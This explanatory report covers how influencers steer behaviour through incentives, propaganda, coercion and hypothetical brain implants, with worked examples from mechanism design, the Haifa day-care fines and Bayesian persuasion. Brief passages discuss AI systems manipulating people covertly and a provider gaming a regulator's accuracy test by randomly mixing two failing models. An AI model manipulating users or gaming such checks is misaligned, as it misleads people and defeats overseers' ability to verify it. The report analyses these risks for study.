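# Incentives, propaganda, coercion and brain implants: how a powerful actor could steer human behaviour

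## What are the four routes, and what does each change in a person's decision?

Governments, companies, political movements and, more recently, AI systems all try to change what large numbers of people do. They can do this in four broad ways: by rewarding an action, changing what people believe about it, threatening those who refuse or, in principle, altering how the brain works. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists have each studied part of this, mostly using different terms. In this report, each of the four ways is a route, the influencer is the person, organisation or AI system that tries to change behaviour, and the target is the person whose behaviour the influencer tries to change.

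A health ministry that wants more adults to have a vaccine could pay fifty dollars to everyone who gets it. This is an incentive, a benefit that depends on the target acting in a certain way and leaves someone who refuses no worse off than before. The ministry could also run television advertisements in which doctors recommend the vaccine. This is propaganda, organised communication meant to change what many people believe or do. The word is usually an accusation, but it covers accurate messages as well as false ones. A third option is to fine unvaccinated people or bar them from their jobs. This is coercion, which means getting compliance by threatening to make the target worse off or by removing the alternatives. The last route is an implant, a device in the brain that records or stimulates nerve cells. No ministry has an implant that would make someone get vaccinated, so for vaccination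 this route is a thought experiment. Governments used the other three during the COVID-19 pandemic, often at the same time.

### The decision as a sum

In the simplest economic model of choice, a person puts a value on each possible outcome of her options, weights each value by how likely she thinks the outcome is, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an act involves a loss of 30 in money, time and discomfort, and brings a benefit worth 100 if it works. If she believes it has a 0.2 chance of working, acting is worth 0.2 × 100 − 30, or −10. Doing nothing is worth 0, so she declines.

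She is 10 short, and the routes differ in where they find the 10. A payment of 11 takes the sum to +1. So does convincing her that the chance of success is 0.31, since 31 − 30 is also 1. A fine of 50 for refusing, which the authorities manage to impose a quarter of the time, leaves acting at −10 but drags refusing down to −12.5, and she acts to avoid the worse of two bad options. In symbols, she acts whenever

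pB + r + qF > c

where p is the believed chance of the benefit B, r is the reward for acting, q is the chance that a refuser has to pay the fine F, and c is the cost of the act. Coercion also has a blunter form that the formula leaves out. If the influencer takes away the option of refusing, her sum stops mattering.

The formula takes for granted how strongly she feels the cost and that she acts on the result. An implant could change either. Stimulation that made the cost feel like 19 instead of 30 would raise the sum from −10 to +1 without paying her or changing any fact she believes. The device could also act between choice and movement. Her arm would then move even though the sum was still −10 and she would rather not act, so it is hard to call the movement a decision.

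The routes do not divide quite so neatly among the terms. Propaganda can change how much an outcome matters to someone as well as how likely it looks. For example, a campaign that ties vaccination to patriotism changes B. The q that matters is the target's own estimate. If she thinks the authorities will fine one refuser in ten, the threat counts for 5 and she ignores it. If she thinks a promised payment of 11 has a 90% chance of arriving, it is worth 9.9 to her, just too little to change her decision. Anyone who pays or threatens therefore also has to convince the target that they will follow through.

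Raising one term can also lower another. Some people take an offer of money as an insult or as a sign that the task is unpleasant. If a payment of 11 lowered the value she places on the act itself by 5, she would stay at home. Economists call it crowding out when a payment, a fine or an order weakens a person's own reasons for acting.

Few people do such arithmetic before a vaccination. The model is useful mainly for identifying which quantity an influencer is trying to move, and how far it has to move before behaviour changes. A campaign that raises her belief from 0.2 to 0.29 has shifted her opinion considerably without affecting what she does.

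### Telling an offer from a threat

A payment of 11 for acting and a guaranteed fine of 11 for refusing create the same gap between her two options, and she acts under either. But starting from 0, she ends at +1 with the payment and at −10 with the fine. The reward and the punishment differ only in how they leave her compared with the situation she would otherwise have been in, which philosophers call the baseline. Most modern discussion of the baseline goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick.

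The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's account of when one person, P, coerces another, Q. P coerces Q if and only if P aims to keep Q from doing something; P tells Q that, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it; Q finds this credible; and Q holds back, partly to make the consequence less likely.

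The list leaves out physical force, because someone in handcuffs is not responding to a proposal. It also counts coercion only when it succeeds, so a robber whose victim refuses and walks away has at most attempted it. Many philosophers accept both restrictions. Others point out that police and prisons use threats and force as one technique, and that both the wall and the penalty for escaping keep an inmate in prison. The wider view is more practical for measuring behaviour, because calculating a success rate requires counting failed attempts too.

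Most of the argument since Nozick has been about the baseline used to tell threats from offers. A robber and a travel agent both propose that something will happen if and only if the target does something. One test compares the outcome the target likes less with what normally happens. The robber is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm. The travel agent is making an offer, because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one. A scheme that pays those who comply and fines those who refuse counts as a threat on this test, because those who refuse end up worse off than normal.

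Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what is likely to happen or what someone has a right to. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. If the baseline is what is likely to happen, the proposal is an offer, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual. But nearly everyone sees it as a threat, because anyone has a right to expect not to be beaten. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers.

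Michael Gorr wanted to use the recipient's preferences as the baseline in every case. But workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on that baseline every employer who dismisses a shirker coerces them. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is still the usual starting point, used a moral baseline. He held that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, and that it coerces only if the target also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

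Harry Frankfurt objected to using what normally happens as the baseline for telling threats from offers. As the course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative, the "subtraction baseline", is roughly how things would stand without the proposer. Without the merchant, customers couldn't buy the goods at any price, so the higher price is still an offer. The slave owner's proposal is a threat because there would be no beating without him. The baseline works less well for a lifeguard who demands cash from a drowning swimmer. The swimmer would also drown if the lifeguard weren't there, so the lifeguard's threat would count as an offer.

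These puzzles arise in ordinary policy. If a government has paid child benefit for years and then stops it for parents who refuse vaccination, that is a threat when measured against last year's payments. A neighbouring government that introduces the same benefit for the first time, with the same condition, is making an offer. Parents in both countries have the same sum at stake, and after ten years it would be hard to say which country had the incentive and which the penalty.

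### Offers to people with no good alternative

Some offers are troubling even though refusing them leaves the target no worse off. In David Zimmerman's example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays just enough to live on. The job is better than starving, but suppose the employer has also been stopping the islanders from building boats. Zimmerman argued that the offer is then coercive, because it should be compared with the life the person could have had without that interference. If the employer had no part in the islander's plight, Zimmerman would call such a low wage exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of a weak position.

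Joan McGregor treated coercion as the exercise of superior bargaining power and gave less weight to how the weaker party became dependent. In her account, the stronger party coerces the weaker one if the weaker party has nowhere else to go and the stronger party takes advantage of its influence over whether some serious evil befalls them. This holds whoever caused the dependence. Joel Feinberg focused on pressure on the will, which has the awkward implication that a sufficiently tempting offer can coerce.

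The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that much of this dispute may be about words, and that seems right for Zimmerman's island. Blocking the boats is the coercion, and the wage is an offer that happens to benefit from it. Distinguishing the two is useful because it directs attention to whoever made the alternatives so bad, who is sometimes also the one making the offer. Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, raised the case of prisoners who volunteer for risky drug experiments in return for a shorter sentence, where the same state imposed the sentence and shortens it.

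American courts met the same difficulty in the 1930s. Congress could not constitutionally order farmers to grow less, so it paid them roughly what the missing crops would have earned. The Supreme Court at first held that the power to give or withhold unlimited benefits was a power to coerce. It later reversed itself, reasoning that treating "motive or temptation" as coercion would create endless difficulties for the law. The later position matches the definitions used here, under which a reward too good to turn down is still an incentive if refusing it would not take away anything the target already had.

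### Where manipulation fits

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving the target or bypassing their reasoning. It is better understood as a way of using the four routes than as a fifth route.

It usually works through persuasion, which means changing a belief or an action through communication alone, whether in one conversation or a mass campaign. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) splits persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. In the worked example, honest persuasion would move the woman's 0.2 towards whatever the evidence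 supports, while a deceiver would move it to 0.31 knowing that the true figure was lower. Other manipulators don't change the number but rush or frighten her so that she doesn't weigh anything. Real conversations mix the two kinds, as in the paper's example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and also shames the client about their body.

The other routes can also involve manipulation. Someone who offers money may not intend to pay, and a blackmailer may be bluffing. An implant that altered someone's preferences without their knowledge would be close to pure manipulation.

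Manipulation is hard to define when nobody has lied. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) names four things to look at: whether the system's training rewards it for changing people, whether it acts with something like intent, whether it acts covertly, and whether it does harm. Covertness best distinguishes manipulation from coercion and open persuasion, since a robber needs the victim to notice the gun and someone making an open argument usually has no reason to hide it.

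Some cases are still hard to classify. When a country makes organ donation the default and lets people opt out, registrations rise sharply, largely because people tend to stay with the default. The form is in plain view, and the change adds no reward, fine or new fact. It only shifts a small effort from one option to the other. Carroll and colleagues discuss such nudges as possibly beneficial manipulation, but also report the objection that they still bypass deliberation.

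### Reward, punishment and resistance

Apart from the implant, the division of routes is old. In *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni sorted power by the means behind it. Coercive power rests on physical sanctions, remunerative power on material rewards, and normative power on symbols such as prestige, ritual and the mass media. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom distinguished authority, exchange and persuasion. Authority in his scheme is broader than coercion, because people often obey a rule because they have come to accept it, without thinking of the penalty. In *The Anatomy of Power* (1983), John Kenneth Galbraith used the labels condign, compensatory and conditioned for power through punishment, reward and belief. None of the three schemes has an obvious place for a device that directly changes how a person values their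 options.

Etzioni also thought that two kinds of power applied to the same people tend to neutralise each other, because force leaves people too alienated to respond to appeals to their ideals, and payment makes such appeals less effective. He cited a wartime study by Robert Merton, who asked 978 people whether it was a good idea to give things to buyers of war bonds. Half were opposed in principle, and many of the others approved only for people who might not buy otherwise. The study measured attitudes rather than sales, and Etzioni conceded that the extent of the effect had yet to be established. He also noted that two kinds of power can reinforce each other, as when a church has more power over a priest than over a parishioner because it controls the priest's income as well as his beliefs.

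The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by its consequences rather than by inner calculation. In his account, behaviour becomes more frequent when it brings certain consequences, which can include food, wages and relief from pain. But punishment has side effects. People under threat may do as the controller wants, or they may emigrate, desert, play truant or turn on whoever is threatening them. In terms of the model, a threat gives the target a reason to look for options that the influencer did not intend, whereas someone who dislikes an offer can just decline it. A character in Skinner's utopian novel *Walden Two* applies this to designing a society, saying that with positive reinforcement "there's no restraint and no revolt".

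*Beyond Freedom and Dignity* supports this with laboratory work, in which animals attack each other after painful shocks, and with many historical examples. One of the shrewder examples is that a state lottery and a tax can take the same amount of money from citizens, but only the tax gets a government voted out. None of this evidence measures how much less people resist rewards, though, and Skinner noticed that people have put up with obvious religious and political control for centuries. He also saw a danger in the quieter method, and wrote that the real threat was a system of slavery "so well designed that it does not breed revolt".

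In *Ethics and Incentives*, Ruth Grant (2006), a political theorist at Duke University, argues that incentives belong beside coercion and persuasion as ways in which some people get others to do what they want. The political scientist David Baldwin had already argued, in *Power and Social Exchange*, that every exchange can be described as a relation of power. Economists tend to see an incentive as a trade, which looks fine if both sides agree to it. But both sides also agree to a bribe, so consent cannot be the only ethical test. Grant also considers the purpose of the incentive and its effect on the character of those involved.

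Critics worry that large payments to poor research volunteers are coercive. Ruth Grant replies, in the CFA Institute interview *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), that nobody would say so if the task were filling in a questionnaire, and that critics should examine what the researchers are asking people to do. She also rejects the common ranking that puts persuasion at the top and coercion at the bottom, because using coercion to enforce a just law is better than fraud. She gives little weight to whether people have a choice, remarking in the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant* that mice in a maze can choose left or right.

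Skinner and Grant agree that a reward is a form of control. Skinner was content to have more of that control, provided it did no harm later. Grant wants whoever holds such control to be accountable for it, as with any other power.

### What to measure

Comparing the routes takes at least five measures. One is the size of the effect, which is easiest to state in percentage points, as the share of people who act with the intervention minus the share who act without it. If 100 people like the woman in the example had sums spread evenly from −50 to +50, half of them would act without any payment. A payment of 11 would also lead those between −11 and 0 to act, an effect of 11 percentage points.

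An incentive costs more as more people respond to it, whereas a threat that everyone obeys never has to be carried out. The influencer in this example cannot tell who needed the money to act, so all 61 people who now act collect their 11. The total is 671, or 61 for each of the 11 extra people. The fine of 50 with a one-in-four chance of enforcement brings in slightly more people, 12.5 on average, and the authorities collect about 470 from those who still refuse. However, they have to pay for inspectors and courts, and deal with any resentment of the kind Skinner predicted.

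Durability is how long the behaviour lasts once the influencer stops. The model predicts that the woman will start declining again when the payments or fines end, unless she has learned from acting that the benefit is more likely than she thought. It also predicts that a changed belief will last until something contradicts it or she forgets it. The model leaves out habits, which people often form.

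Reach is the number of people an influencer can get to. It ranges from one patient at a time for a surgeon to millions at once for a broadcast.

The last measure, detectability, is how easily the target, an outside observer or an authority can tell that influence is going on, who is behind it and what it is for. An intervention may be detectable in some of these respects but not others. Everyone can see a cash payment, but Skinner observed, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, that people do not feel the control when a reward moves them. Detectability is also hard to measure. The simplest method is to ask people whether someone has been trying to influence them, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be mistaken about how a system works, and that being asked can make them more likely to say yes.

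## How do incentives steer people, and where do they fail?

An influencer who pays people to act can't just ask which of them would have acted for nothing, since nobody gains by admitting it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with such problems. It works out rules under which self-interested people, acting on what they privately know, produce the outcome a designer wants. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes it as game theory in reverse. A game theorist predicts how people will play under given rules, whereas a mechanism designer starts from the result and looks for rules that would lead to it.

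Mechanism design began in 1960 with the economist Leonid Hurwicz. He defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns them into an outcome, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). In an auction, the messages are bids and the rule usually gives the object to the highest bidder. A cash offer is also a mechanism, though the only messages are yes and no.

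### Private information

Suppose a city wants ten residents to give up their cars, and each car off the road is worth 400 to it. Five residents would do it for 100 and the other five would need 300. If the city knew who was who, it could pay each resident their price, spend 2,000 and come out 2,000 ahead. But it doesn't know, and if it asks, everyone will say 300. Offering everyone 300 removes all ten cars and leaves the city 1,000 ahead. Offering 100 removes only five cars but leaves it 1,500 ahead. A city that wants to come out as far ahead as possible will therefore offer 100, and five residents will keep cars they would have given up for 300, even though removing each one is worth 400 to the city.

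Any scheme the city tries has to meet two conditions. The first, the participation constraint, is that nobody ends up worse off by taking part than by staying out. This also keeps the scheme an incentive rather than a threat. The second, incentive compatibility, which Hurwicz introduced in 1972, is that each person's best choice is to tell the truth or do what the designer wants.

Meeting both conditions is expensive. The city might offer a choice between a sure payment and a one-in-four chance of getting 300, hoping that only the reluctant residents will choose the gamble. But a resident who would accept 100 could pretend to be reluctant and gain 200 a quarter of the time, or 50 on average. To stop him, the city has to make the sure payment at least 150. It then pays 50 more to each of the five willing residents and gains an average of only 25 from each reluctant one, so it would do better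 with the flat offer of 100.

There are countless other schemes, some with several rounds of bidding or haggling, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check them all. If a scheme produces some outcome when everyone plays their best strategy, the designer could produce the same outcome by asking everyone for their private information under rules that make honesty the best answer. Suppose every resident has a broker who haggles as cleverly as possible on their behalf. A resident has no reason to lie to the broker, who would then pursue the wrong goals. The designer can write the brokers' strategies into the rules, so that each resident does best by telling the truth. Roger Myerson extended the principle to cover hidden actions as well as hidden facts. It is most useful for proving limits, because showing that no scheme of this simple kind can achieve something rules out every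 other scheme too.

### Hidden effort

Sometimes the influencer cannot see what the target does. Suppose a firm sends a saleswoman to win a contract. Working hard raises her chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8, but she would need 10 in pay to make up for the effort. The firm sees only whether she wins. A flat wage gives her no reason to work hard, so the firm offers a bonus, b, for winning. Working hard is then worth 0.8b − 10 to her and coasting is worth 0.4b, so she works hard only if b is at least 25. Since she wins 80% of the time when she works hard, a bonus of 25 costs the firm 20 on average, twice the amount that would make up for her effort.

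The extra 10 goes to her because she could have coasted and still collected the bonus 40% of the time. If the firm could see her effort, it could pay her 10 for working hard and nothing otherwise. The extra 10 can stop the firm from offering the bonus. Working hard adds 0.4 to the chance of winning, so a bonus that costs 20 pays off only if the contract is worth at least 50 to the firm. With perfect monitoring, 25 would be enough. If the contract is worth 40, the firm will let her coast, even though her effort would add 16 on average at a cost of 10.

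In general, the smallest bonus that works is the cost of effort divided by the difference that effort makes to the chance of earning the bonus. The firm could also tie the bonus to some other signal, such as a supervisor's report. For an effort that costs 10, the figures would be:

| Chance of bonus with effort | Chance without effort | Smallest bonus | Average cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
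| 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 12.50 | 11.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The firm could save the extra 10 without better information by demanding a deposit of 10 and paying 25 for a win. This would leave her with no surplus, but still just willing to work. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, rule this out by assuming that payments never run from the worker to the employer, an assumption known as limited liability. It is usually realistic, because few employees would or could put up money against their own failure. The firm pays the extra 10 because it cannot take anything from her when she fails.

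When work can have several outcomes, the best payment scheme can look strange. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, a worker can make no effort, a moderate effort that costs the worker 1 or a high effort that costs 2, and the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the employer. The employer does best by paying 3 for the top result and nothing for the middle one. High effort produces the top result five times in six and moderate effort only half the time, so the top result is better evidence of high effort. This scheme earns the employer 3.5 on average, against 3 from the best scheme that gives the worker a fixed share of the value. In more complicated cases, the best scheme can even pay less for a better result. Small errors in the assumed probabilities can upset such schemes, which may be why commissions and other fixed shares are so common.

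AI can make incentives cheaper by moving an employer down the table. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies people whom AI companies pay to judge which of two answers is better, work that is easy to do carelessly. In the paper, the company checks a sample of judgements against an expert's, or tests whether the annotator's answers are consistent, and bases pay on whether the annotator passes. The more samples it checks, the more closely the result follows the quality of the work. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), a client buys AI work from a provider without seeing which model the provider used. As the client runs more tests, the provider's profit falls, and when an affordable inspection reveals the model, the payment falls towards the provider's cost. The client gains only if inspection costs less than the profit it removes. That profit corresponds to the saleswoman's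 extra 10, so making an incentive cheaper for the influencer also makes it worth less to the target.

### Limits on any designer

Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no incentive scheme can achieve some outcomes. In one example, a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them, and either might value it more. If both act in their own interest and must be willing to take part, no scheme can ensure both that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more and that the buyer's payment covers what the seller receives.

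The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example in which a buyer and a seller each place a value on an object, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. The seller gains by asking for more than the object is worth to her, and the buyer gains by bidding less than it is worth to him. In the best equilibrium, they therefore trade only when his value is at least 0.25 above hers. His value is higher in half of all pairings, but they trade in only 28%. They miss the deals with the least to gain, so they still capture about 84% of the possible gains, and no scheme without outside money does better in this case.

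Other cases are worse. The size of the worst-case loss was unknown for decades, until Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best feasible scheme always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that in some cases it can capture no more. Earlier work had only placed the guaranteed share between 0.317 and 0.736. However, the designer has to know how likely each value is, and the best scheme can be complicated and fragile. A sturdier scheme would make honesty the best choice whatever the other side does. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) shows that such schemes cannot guarantee any fixed share of the gains, even if they are allowed to charge the buyer more than they pass on to the seller.

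Babaioff and colleagues also note that an outside subsidy removes the impossibility. In the standard solution, the buyer pays the value that the seller reports, and the seller receives the value that the buyer reports. Neither can get a better price by lying. If the object is worth 40 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and someone else has to supply the other 30, which is the entire gain from the trade. A government might pay that for a deal that also benefits other people, but a firm that depends on commissions for its income could not.

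The same difficulty arises when a group has to pay for something that everyone will use. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and is worth 50, 40 and 30 to three villagers. Under a scheme devised by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each villager pays the cost minus what the other two say the bridge is worth to them. Each does best by answering honestly, but they would then pay 30, 20 and 10, which covers only 60 of the cost. A later scheme balances the budget, but some people would rather stay out of it, so it works only if taking part is compulsory. If a project needs everyone's free agreement, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows, sometimes even when everyone knows that all of them could gain.

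The Academy suggests that this may help explain why English villages decided to enclose fields and drain marshes much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity for these decisions when English ones did not. The evidence is only a historical correlation, but the theory does give governments a reason to tax people for roads and drains instead of asking for contributions. Ghoroghi draws a similar lesson for policies on renovating buildings to save energy, where owners and occupants bargain with different information. No policy can ensure all three of the following goals together, which are that every worthwhile renovation happens, that everyone joins freely and that the scheme pays for itself, so its designers have to decide which one to give up.

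### The day-care fines

These results depend on people responding to a price in the expected direction. The best-known counterexample comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested how parents respond to a fine for collecting their children late. A fine is a threat, not a reward, but the study is relevant to both because each attaches a price to an act.

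The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for pickups at least ten minutes late. The other four made no change. Twelve weeks later the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

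Late pickups at the six fined centres averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine, 16 while it was in force and 19 after it ended. At the other four, which had no fine, they fell from 10 to 9 and then 8. Each centre had about 34 children and opened five days a week, so the share of pickups that were late at the fined centres rose from roughly 5% to 10% and then 11%. Lateness rose over the first three or four weeks of the fine and then levelled off.

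Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could only guess at the consequences of being late repeatedly, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. Once the fine appeared, they had reason to think it was the worst they would face. The more famous explanation, crowding out, is that parents had been punctual because they felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling bad once they were paying. The fine was also low compared with the price of a babysitter, which was then 15 to 20 shekels an hour in Israel. Both explanations fit the finding that lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because parents still knew what they had learned, and a lost sense of obligation might not come back.

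The same researchers repeated the experiment with ten centres, this time following each family. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), lateness again rose under the fine and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often.

*Is a fine still a price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite in a survey. It described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked what they would do. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. A fine for under-reporting income tax produced the same pattern. Respondents showed very little sign of crowding out, although appeals to social norms did affect them. The survey measured only what people thought they would do. The field experiments measured behaviour, but at only a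 few centres in one country. Together they suggest that a small fine can backfire where the rules are vague and people feel some obligation, but not that fines generally do. Gneezy and Rustichini thought that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual.

### Payments that worked and payments that didn't

*Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) gives a cleaner test of rewards. The researchers randomly divided 808 smartphone users in Tokyo and Osaka into four groups for one week in February 2024. One group got a message encouraging them to walk. Another also earned 10 yen, about 7 US cents, for every 1,000 steps, up to 12,000 steps a day. For a third group, the same amount went to disaster relief, and the fourth could choose between the cash and the donation.

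The cash added 1,006 steps a day over the baseline of 5,743 in the group that got only the message. The donations added 170, too few to distinguish from chance. In the group with a choice, 81% took the cash, and the average gain was 591 steps. So a payment of a few cents got people to walk noticeably more. But someone who went from the baseline to about 6,750 steps would earn some 67 yen a day, nearly all of it for steps they would have taken anyway. The 1,000 extra steps therefore cost close to 67 yen, well above the headline rate of 10 yen.

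Sasaki and colleagues also asked 1,200 local officials and 1,200 company employees to predict how much the donation scheme would increase walking, and both groups greatly overestimated the effect. In a separate survey, members of the public liked a local government more if its walking event offered donations rather than cash, although the difference was only borderline significant. An organisation can therefore have a reason to keep an incentive even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

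Financial rewards can fail too. In the spring of 2024, the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts held a two-month contest to get students and staff to drive less. *How (Not) to Incentivize Sustainable Mobility?* (Sticher, Wallimann and Balthasar, 2024) reports the results for 195 participants. A tracking app awarded them two points for a trip on foot or by bicycle, one for public transport and none for driving. In one group, each point raised the chance of winning a travel voucher. In another, the three highest scorers won vouchers. In the control group, scores did not affect the draw. Neither kind of prize had a detectable effect on scores, which averaged roughly 300 points. Given the margins of error, the prizes could have raised scores by about 10 to 15% at most.

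The prizes came to 16.15 Swiss francs per person, or 0.26 francs a day, and Sticher and colleagues suggest that this was too little. The size of the prizes can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese payments were also tiny. Based on the published scores, cycling instead of driving would have added about 0.10 francs to expected winnings in the lottery group, more than the Japanese walkers got for 1,000 steps. But the walkers were certain of their money and could earn it by taking a longer route to the shops. The Swiss participants had only a chance of a prize, and might have had to buy a bicycle or change how they got to work. Sticher and colleagues cite other trials that did change how people travel. Small payments per kilometre increased cycling to work or school in Czech cities, and a Norwegian experiment found gains from both fixed payments and a lottery, though the lottery's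 were slightly smaller.

The evidence on what happens after payment stops is thin. The Japanese walkers were back to normal within a week, with an estimated difference of 24 steps a day. This is also evidence against strong crowding out, because a large loss of their own motivation would have left them walking less than the control group. However, a week of small payments may be too short to have that effect. In a large Swedish trial, a free period on public transport did have lasting effects, apparently because people formed a habit. The free travel gave people experience of a service they might not have tried, whereas the walkers presumably learned little about walking. This would fit the idea that a payment's effect lasts mainly when people learn something from the behaviour it encourages, but three or four trials cannot establish that.

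### Gaming the measure

Even if the prizes in the Swiss contest had raised scores, they might not have reduced emissions. Sticher and colleagues found essentially no relationship between participants' scores and their estimated carbon emissions. People who travelled more earned more points, however clean or dirty their trips were. In an extreme case, someone who took a flight and two walks would outscore someone who stayed at home. Deducting points for driving would have corrected this, but participants could then have switched off the app whenever they got into a car.

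Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed, as Dütting and colleagues explain, that no payment based on results will get people to do what the influencer wants if they can produce the same pattern of results more easily by doing something else. For example, if shaking a phone registers exactly as walking does, paying more per step will only lead to more shaking, so the influencer needs a different measure.

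Combining several measures doesn't always help. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a regulator who can observe only how an AI system performs. Suppose the rule requires 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% for the first group and 50% for the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider who picks one of the two at random for each query will score 72.5% for both groups and pass, without improving either model. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out every provider who breaks a rule, and admit every one who meets it, only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails. Checklists of several criteria typically don't satisfy this condition. The regulator can tighten the rule until all such mixtures fail, but will then turn away some providers who met the original rule.

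AI can check far more work than a human inspector, but it can also fake the reviews, essays and clicks that earn a reward, with less effort than producing real ones. Where faking gets easier faster than checking does, incentives will become less effective, even if the monitoring looks good.

### Pay and attention on platforms

Software already runs incentives for millions of people. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft raise fares where passengers outnumber drivers, to draw drivers there, and have offered bonuses for completing a set number of trips in a week. The app records every journey, so drivers do little work that the company can't see and would have to pay extra to encourage. A bonus with a threshold also motivates drivers very unevenly. If a driver gets 60 for finishing 40 trips, the last trip is worth an extra 60 to someone who has done 39, but the bonus no longer motivates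 someone who has done only 20 by the final evening.

The company doesn't know the lowest pay each driver would accept, and the city has the same problem with the car owners. But a company with years of records of which offers a driver took or refused can estimate that figure. It could then make lower offers to drivers who are likely to work anyway, and keep the money that a uniform rate would have given them. Critics call this algorithmic wage discrimination. Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies do it, because each driver sees only their own offers.

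Social media platforms reward people mostly with attention. Someone who posts a video may get views, likes and followers, and on some platforms a share of the advertising revenue. Other users supply the likes, so they cost the platform almost nothing, however many people they influence. The platform's ranking software determines who sees a post, so changing the ranking changes the rewards for everyone who posts.

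The choice of measure also matters. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a brand deciding whether to pay a TikTok personality a flat fee, by the view or by the sale. Paying by the view rewards anything that gets people to look. Facebook had a similar problem after it began in 2018 to favour posts that drew comments and reshares, with the stated aim of encouraging meaningful contact between friends. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it drew more comments and reshares.

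## How much has mass propaganda changed what people do?

An influencer can also change only what people know, leaving their rewards and penalties as they are. Economists call the theory of how to do this information design. As Kamenica (2019) explains in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, it is the reverse of mechanism design, in which the designer takes people's information as given and changes the rules. The theory is a good place to start because it is about how far information can move people who are fully rational and know what the influencer wants.

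### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. Suppose a judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report everything he finds.

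Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts only when a defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts 30. He gets more convictions with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the people it flags are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict all 60. She knows that he chose the test to get convictions, but she has no reason to ignore the results.

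The prosecutor can't get a 61st conviction, because at least half of the people the judge convicts have to be guilty and only 30 of the 100 defendants are. More generally, a rational person's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to what she believed before. If she could predict that the evidence would raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Here, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty rises from 30% to 50% in 60 cases and falls to zero in the other 40, so the average is still 30%.

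Nobody has lied to the judge, but she gets only 70 cases out of 100 right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence.

Even perfectly rational people are much easier to persuade when they are already close to acting. The prosecutor could get at most 20 convictions if only 10 defendants in 100 were guilty, but he could get 90 if 45 were guilty. The woman deciding about a vaccination believed it had a 0.2 chance of working and would act only if she believed the chance was at least 0.3, so a health ministry bound by the prosecutor's rules could get her to act at most two times in three.

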